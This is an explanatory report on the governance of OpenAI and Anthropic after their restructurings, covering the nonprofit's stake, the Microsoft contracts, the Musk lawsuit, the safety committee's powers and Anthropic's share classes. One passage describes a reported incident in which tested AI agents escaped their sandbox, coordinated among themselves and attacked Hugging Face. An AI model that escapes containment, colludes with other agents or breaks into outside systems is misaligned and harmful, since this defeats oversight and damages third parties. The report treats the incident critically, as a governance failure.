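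Control is harder to price than profit, and the $130 billion figure doesn't include it. The figure is 26% of a valuation set by investors who were buying ordinary shares, not the right to appoint the board. The nonprofit kept that right and an approval right over safety decisions, but it gave up direct management of the business. It also gave up the choice not to sell AGI at all, which it had because Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI. The Not For Private Gain statement, written by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates, calls giving up that choice a "poignant loss".

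### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It can buy them only if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that mark, the more shares it can buy. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from October 2025 would make the company worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

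Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant could provide. The warrant restores some of the Foundation's old claim on the gains from extreme success, but without that number outsiders can't tell how much. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant's deadline and price target give the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though it is supposed to halt unsafe releases.

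The ordinary shares have a similar effect at lower valuations. Under the caps, extra profit from a subscription or an advertisement was unlikely to reach the nonprofit. The Foundation now has a share of any profit, so its financial interest in product decisions is much closer to that of other shareholders.

### Was the charity underpaid?

Mowshowitz estimates the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He argues that most of the money OpenAI might make comes from scenarios in which it earns over $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit would have received most of the money in those scenarios. OpenAI had encouraged this view. Its president, Greg Brockman, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that the public had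 given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to.

Evidence about Microsoft supports the critics. In January 2023, when the caps were in force, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a memo that a total investment of $13 billion would return $92 billion, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Microsoft's new shares were worth about $135 billion on the day of the exchange, and their value is not capped.

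Mowshowitz also disputes the argument that OpenAI needed to remove the caps to raise money. OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to any new investors who demanded them and kept the caps on existing investments. The investors' right to turn their money into debt was not much of a threat either, because those who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back at $500 billion. This is a strong objection to the terms given to early investors, but it is weaker for SoftBank, whose later investment depended partly on the change.

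The charity arguably gained from the change. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and its claim on profits would pay out only after investors had received hundreds of billions of dollars. It now shares in profits alongside the other shareholders and can sell stock long before investors receive that much. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described this as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old structure, the board could also keep weakening the charity's claim by agreeing to higher profit caps with new investors. The nonprofit received more than four times the $30 billion reported in January 2025, and it kept control.

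Both cases are partly right. The charity did well compared with OpenAI's first plan, but it was probably underpaid for the rights it already held. For a 26% stake to match the old claim at a $500 billion valuation, the caps on investors' returns would have had to total $370 billion. That is about $100 billion more than Levine's estimate, even before counting the extra value of a claim on returns above the caps. The warrant closes some of the gap. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing the caps and its advisers' calculations.

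Even Mowshowitz is reasonably happy with the control terms, and writes that they matter more than the money if they last. He doubts whether they will, because a company under investor pressure always has a reason to weaken them.

### The Foundation's stake and grants since 2025

The Foundation's exact stake today is not public. OpenAI has reported the 26% figure only as of the closing, and the percentage falls whenever the company issues shares to others. It has probably fallen already. By April 2026, Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business.

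Suppose OpenAI sells new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, and the Foundation buys none. This would dilute the Foundation's stake from 26% to 23.4% (26% × 0.9). At the $852 billion valuation given in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), that stake would be worth about $199 billion.

The sale doesn't make the Foundation poorer if the new investors pay a fair price. Just before the sale, the company was worth 90% of $852 billion, or $767 billion, and the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $199 billion, the same as afterward. The Foundation does give up some of the company's later growth, but it keeps its full power to appoint directors, because that power comes from a special class of shares.

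On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. If the Foundation still owned 26% of OpenAI, the equity figure implies that the company was worth about $539 billion.

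The share rights are probably the warrant, which would make $26.8 billion the first public indication of its value. That value would raise the Foundation's total to about 31% of the company and support the critics' argument. The warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold, so it can be worth that much only if the valuers thought such a rise was a real possibility, or if it covers a very large number of shares. If such a rise was a real possibility, the old claim on everything above the caps was valuable too.

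In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. That was about 0.025% of its year-end assets, though the Foundation had held its shares for only nine weeks by then. Most of the money came from the People-First AI Fund, which announced $40.5 million in December 2025 for projects in AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, according to Fortune (2026). The fund added $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned another $50 million later in the year, Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported.

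The Foundation's larger promises will take longer to judge. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable when it announced the sum. Taylor has spoken of about $1 billion for 2026. The Foundation had approved commitments of that size over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars by early December, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

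The law may not force the Foundation to give money away faster. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits are concerned about whether a charity so closely tied to one company can be independent and accountable.

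### Microsoft's new terms

OpenAI's recent funding rounds reduced Microsoft's economic stake from 32.5% to roughly 27%, according to Microsoft (2025). The day after the deal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors on the company's earnings call that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment". Microsoft also negotiated new contract terms with OpenAI, which the two companies revised six months later.

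| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who supplies OpenAI's computing | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, though products normally ship first on Azure |
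| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total limit |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products it resells | None |

Microsoft's cloud exclusivity ended only in part in October 2025, although some news reports announced that it was over. OpenAI could now buy computing from anyone without offering the business to Microsoft first, but developers who wanted its API through a large cloud service still had to use Azure. Microsoft (2026) announced the end of that restriction on 27 April.

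Amazon's investment in OpenAI helps explain the revision. OpenAI had also agreed to use Amazon's chips, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement, though it took no legal action. Microsoft then gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of Microsoft's sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

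The revision also took AGI out of the payment terms. Under the contracts before October 2025, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring that it had built AGI. The October agreement required a panel of experts to verify any declaration. Since April, OpenAI's payments have not depended on its technical progress. Quartz (2026) reports that the rate is still 20% of revenue. *The Information*, a technology news site, put the total limit at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue at that rate.

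These contracts affected OpenAI's products more directly than its change of legal form did, and they would have limited an ordinary corporation in the same way. The contracts determined which clouds could offer the API. The October agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let most of the case go to trial. According to a summary in AI Law Wiki, she found genuine factual disputes about whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI's leaders breached their duties, and whether Musk relied on their promises. Microsoft still had to answer a claim that it aided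 and abetted the others.

Musk asked for up to $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the recapitalization, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The last request threatened OpenAI most, because investors had bought shares that depended on the new structure.

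The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and much of the testimony concerned motives. Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Altman also said Musk wanted control to pass to his own children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit arm, but not one that overshadowed the charity and gave its leaders stakes worth billions, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). He also admitted knowing about early talks on a for-profit structure, but said Altman had reassured him at the time, according to Quartz (2026).

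Both accounts come from people with a lot to gain, and both can be true. Evidence that Musk wanted to own OpenAI weakens his claim that he was defending a charity, but it doesn't show that the charity later received a fair price.

The jury also heard some evidence on price. Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had twice given up significant value to others, first when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and again in the 2025 recapitalization, Piedmont Exedra reported. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, replied that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and in some cases had no quantitative analysis to support his opinions, according to Local News Matters. Another defence expert, the forensic accountant Louis Dudney, traced Musk's donations and found that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. That finding addresses a charge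 that OpenAI misspent the $38 million, but it has little bearing on the company OpenAI later built.

Musk's lawyers tried to show that the charity had become a shell. Nadella said under cross-examination that he was unaware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and he could not name any grants it had made or research it had produced.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, he had known, or reasonably should have known, about OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure years before 2024. The jury's findings were advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted them, citing substantial evidence, and dismissed the case. The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing.

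Musk, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, called this a "calendar technicality" and said the result would set a precedent for looting charities. He promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of early December 2026, no decision on an appeal had been reported.

Even after the verdict, no court has decided whether Musk's donations created a binding charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke their founding commitments, or whether 26% and a warrant were a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. California's agreement reserves all of the attorney general's rights and leaves other lawsuits unaffected. It also depends on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact, so Bonta or a successor could revisit the price if OpenAI withheld one.

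## What the OpenAI Foundation can stop or change

The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI Group comes from its special class of shares and from 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The Foundation can choose the company's directors and stop the release of a model, but it has much less say over prices, advertising and the rest of the business.

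### The powers and who can enforce them

The table is based on the agreement with the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice listed very similar terms when it finished its review.

| Power | Who uses it | What it allows | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The Foundation's board | Filling every seat on the Group's board, and dismissing anyone who holds one | The Foundation, through its special shares |
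| Approving major changes | The Foundation's board, in writing | Blocking a sale of the company, a new mission, or new shares that vote on directors | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Halting a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Requiring safeguards, or stopping a model altogether | The Foundation, under a contract with the Group; the attorneys general |
| Mission-only rule | The Group's directors and the committee's members | Setting aside shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
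| Staff and resources | The Foundation's board | Requiring the Group to supply people, research and technology free of charge | The Foundation, under a second contract |
| Notice of governance changes | The attorneys general | Time to examine a change before the Foundation agrees to it | California's attorney general, in San Francisco's Superior Court |

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can help remove them. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain explained that a two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss a director, though shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. When the recapitalization closed, shareholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft held less than half the shares, so they could not reach two-thirds without one of those two. Investors might therefore remove a director they considered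 too cautious, but they could not take over the board, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

If new investors want a vote on directors when OpenAI lists its shares, the Foundation could use its approval right to refuse. The listing could be one of the largest stock market debuts in history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The attorneys general have no veto of their own. Bonta gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the change, but he would have to go to court to stop it.

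Both offices can also act against the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the charity, for example by letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They would first have to learn of the neglect. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives four times a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, so a user or employee who thinks OpenAI has broken it would probably have to persuade Bonta to act.

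### Halting a release

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left it that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can attend every meeting of the Group's board but cannot vote, and he must receive all the safety information its directors receive.

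The committee reviews a release late in the process. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group first judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The committee can then ask for more tests, require extra safeguards or refuse the release, even if the model is below the framework's risk thresholds. For example, if a model scores just under the threshold for hacking ability but the testers suspect it could have done better, the committee could stop a release that the framework would permit.

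The committee has used this power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's judgment, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

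OpenAI has not published the two documents that define the committee's authority, a board resolution of September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and the company. If management ignored a halt, the Foundation could sue under the contract or replace the Group's directors, but neither step would undo a release. The committee's authority is also less permanent than a legal requirement would be, because it exists by agreement and the Foundation's main obligation before changing it is to tell the attorney general in advance. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, proposes mandatory board committees on safety and security at AI start-ups.

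### Where the mission-only rule stops

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter replaces a PBC's usual balancing duty and requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, so outsiders have to infer this from the agreements.

The rule against weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions clearly covers releasing a model that could help people break into computer networks. If a three-month delay would cost $2 billion in sales, the directors may not count that loss to shareholders as a reason to go ahead. The rule should also cover decisions about training and testing an unreleased model, because the Safety and Security Committee oversees development as well as deployment.

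The rule probably doesn't cover advertising or subscription prices, so directors can weigh profit in the usual way when they decide on these. It probably doesn't cover lobbying either. Not For Private Gain regretted that the attorneys general had not explicitly extended the rule to lobbying, since a company's commercial interest in a new safety law can easily conflict with the public's interest.

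It is less clear whether the rule covers a companion feature for lonely or vulnerable users. OpenAI separately promised California that it would keep mitigating risks "to teens and others" from its AI, which suggests that Bonta's office saw harm to individual users as a safety matter. But that promise is in a different paragraph, which does not ban considering profit, and the Preparedness Framework concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, not emotional dependence. The broader reading fits the ordinary meaning of "safety" better, but the Group's directors will be the first to interpret the rule, and the narrower reading would let them consider the feature's revenue. Military work raises a similar question, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the company's 2026 Pentagon contract.

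Even inside the boundary, the rule restricts directors' reasons more than their decisions. They cannot release a risky model to enrich shareholders, but they can argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier and that the release would bring in the money needed to do so. A more cautious director could cite OpenAI's Charter to argue for waiting, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who the directors are.

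### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board; only Kolter did not. If the Foundation used its power to dismiss the Group's directors, its own directors would therefore mostly be dismissing themselves. Transformer had raised this concern at the time of the recapitalization, saying that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman".

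OpenAI says the overlap is meant to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors know the business well, and they can't claim that management hid what they heard at the other board's meetings. But they owe different duties on each board, and in a conflict they would have to set aside the interests of a company they also direct. The agreement with California requires them to take yearly training on this from the Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

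Many directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also OpenAI customers. The Group's board decides which of its members count as independent.

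Under its Delaware commitment, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have two Foundation directors who were not on the Group's board. The Foundation met this requirement in September by appointing Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

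California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current" director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the original members should have left the Group's board, which would have reduced the overlap. Christiano's arrival instead left the overlap at nine. Neither attorney general appears to have said publicly which reading applies.

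Christiano is likely to be outspoken on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But on the full Foundation board, the directors who serve on both boards can outvote him and Kolter nine to two.

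### Why the board lost in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors had more legal power over OpenAI than they have now, but they could not keep Altman out when employees with job offers from Microsoft opposed his dismissal. Three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. The directors' power to remove a chief executive did not let them make the staff stay. Had the staff gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few people left to build its models. Investors also applied pressure, although they could not vote the directors out. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report from that week that some investors were considering suing the board.

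Critics of the new structure start from this episode. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal position. Robert Weissman, also of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two formal delays weakens that claim, but it doesn't show how the Foundation would fare in a larger conflict.

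A similar conflict could now be harder for the Foundation to win. Employees hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value, so they have more to lose from a long halt. The Foundation's own wealth is also mostly OpenAI stock, which would fall in value if the staff left. But delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees don't always favour speed. By October 2026, 394 of them had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Some staff might take the committee's side in a dispute over a dangerous model.

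### What critics found after a year

In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain checked each of the 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, usually because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It rated three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the Group's directors. The coalition judged the promise on teenagers' safety partly met because OpenAI had added protections but faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general over whether they were adequate. One commitment was too opaque to rate. Two were not yet due, and Christiano's appointment, which came after the update, addresses one of them.

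The doubt about the mission-only rule comes mainly from a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading the models' reasoning on these tests.

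These were poor safety decisions, but the public record does not show that anyone made them for shareholders' benefit, which is what the rule forbids. The evidence therefore supports calling them "potentially noncompliant", but probably nothing stronger. Whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes is a more awkward question for the Foundation. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation. The incident also shows a weakness in relying on the power to halt releases, because the agents did their damage during testing.

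Not For Private Gain also objects to OpenAI's use of two safety policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework; for instance, it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it makes outside testing optional. Under California law, OpenAI faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the Governance Framework, and the coalition worries that it will take the stricter Preparedness Framework less seriously. The committee can still require the stricter safeguards, so its willingness to do so matters more.

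The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the September update. Before the recapitalization, it said more broadly that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". In August 2026 it announced new safeguards, a slower pace of training and a coming revision of the Preparedness Framework. But Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial fits the critics' account better. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". A chair who sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker may not push it to supervise the company closely.

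### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe what the three had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

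The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organization that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time and now feared that their former colleagues were afraid to speak.

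The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. OpenAI could support its account by naming the policy it says the researchers broke and disclosing whether it had enforced that policy before.

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee first, along with two other oversight bodies. Whatever it concludes about the researchers' conduct, the committee has good reason to examine the dismissals. Its members work part-time and depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong. If employees become afraid to do so, the committee may approve a release without knowing about its problems. However, management normally decides whom to dismiss, and OpenAI could treat these cases as ordinary personnel matters.

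### Signs of working oversight

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A delayed release is the easiest result to see. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. Delaying a release hurts a company with so many competitors. But the delay is evidence of the Foundation's influence only if the committee demanded it or management expected the committee to do so.

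A recorded refusal would be stronger evidence than a delay, since software companies delay products for their own reasons. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require records of the committee's decisions, written at the time. A useful record would include the model, the date, what management proposed, what the committee required instead and what the company then changed. OpenAI could leave out technical details that might help an attacker. A summary would fit in the Group's annual public report, and outsiders could compare it with the models' release dates.

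The third sign is a staff that works for the committee. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. By September it had announced people to run grants and operations, but no chief executive and nobody to oversee the company. OpenAI Group cannot easily refuse to help, because the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. But employees borrowed from the company would still depend on it for their careers. The Foundation's own staff could question a release without that worry, and a charity with well over $100 billion in assets can afford to hire them.

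## Who controls Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, but the investors who buy them cannot outvote its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders can decide who fills the other three seats. The trust has no economic stake in Anthropic, so it loses no money if the directors it elects hold back a profitable model. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large part of the company it controls.

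### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as the children of a family. The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which trustees manage to achieve a goal, as Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The goal is to make sure Anthropic's directors balance profit against the company's mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company had in mind "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The release of a model that could help people attack computer networks would presumably be one.

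The trust has five trustee positions, and no trustee may have a financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Each trustee serves a one-year term, which the trustees can renew without limit. Shareholders have no vote on appointments or renewals. This protects the trustees from investors, but it also means that no outsider can replace them if they become passive.

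Four trustees were in office at the time of the listing, and one position was vacant. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

The trustees advise the board, and Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives the trust time to object through the directors it elected, but it does not give the trustees a veto. Under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who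 will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), although the business magazine Bilanz wrote in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can stop company decisions. A trustee who objects to a new feature in Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has to persuade directors, who must then instruct management.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. In 2023 Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust, which at first let it elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four directors on a board that now has seven seats.

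The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but for about five months in 2026 it gave up that majority by not filling a seat. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined three other directors in Class T seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter in force that autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

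### Votes and economic rights by share class

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A to the public. The table draws on the prospectus and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
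|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share on general matters; 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT, which has a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general vote | None |
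| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees, but not the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The largest outside investors hold Class N shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, before a small dilution from extra shares sold by the underwriters. Together they have more than a quarter of the economic stake but no say in general votes. If Amazon sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain votes, but Class A's total voting power stays at 49.9%, divided among more shares.

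Partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. Several of them supply its chips and computing capacity under contracts that set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that the contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

### Electing the seven directors

Suppose three seats are up for election by the general vote, and every holder of Class A stock supports a rival list of candidates. The rival list gets 49.9% of the votes, but the founders use their Class F share to cast the other 50.1% for their own list, which wins all three seats. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

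Selling more stock does not weaken the founders' voting control, because Class F's votes rise with the number of Class A shares. If there are *A* Class A shares, the Class F share carries *A* × 50.1/49.9 votes. With 10 billion Class A shares, that is about 10.04 billion votes, and if Anthropic issues another 2 billion, it becomes about 12.05 billion. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their majority is larger than Class F alone gives them.

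A majority of the founders who remain in their jointly owned company decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders would decide the election. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a candidate, 60% of Class F votes do too.

The trust elects the other four directors without a shareholder vote. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes a limit on this power for one "designated" director. When the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

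This exception is important because the trust needs the designated seat for its majority. The trustees might want to fill it with someone who thinks Anthropic is releasing models too quickly, and the nominating committee might refuse. If the employees then support the trust, the candidate joins the board and the trust has chosen four of the seven directors. If they reject the candidate, the trust has only the three seats that it can fill on its own authority, the same number as the founders. It could presumably propose somebody else, but either the committee or the employees would have to accept that candidate.

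Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors in charge of nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder who is also its president and board chair, on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She therefore has a voice in whether to contest the trust's choice.

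### Overruling the trust

Outside investors can't overrule the trust through an ordinary shareholder vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can. On this reading, the founders' 50.1% of the vote isn't enough without the employees. This is consistent with an earlier report in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that employees would receive special stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

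People who discuss the override often quote percentages from older charters, which applied to a private company with different classes of stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found two routes in one of them that probably correspond to the override:

- **Approval by separate groups.** This route needed the consent of founders holding voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock (shares from an early funding round), and at least 75% of the votes belonging to the other voting preferred stock.
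- **Approval by nearly everyone.** This route needed at least 85% of all general votes, not counting the trust's own.

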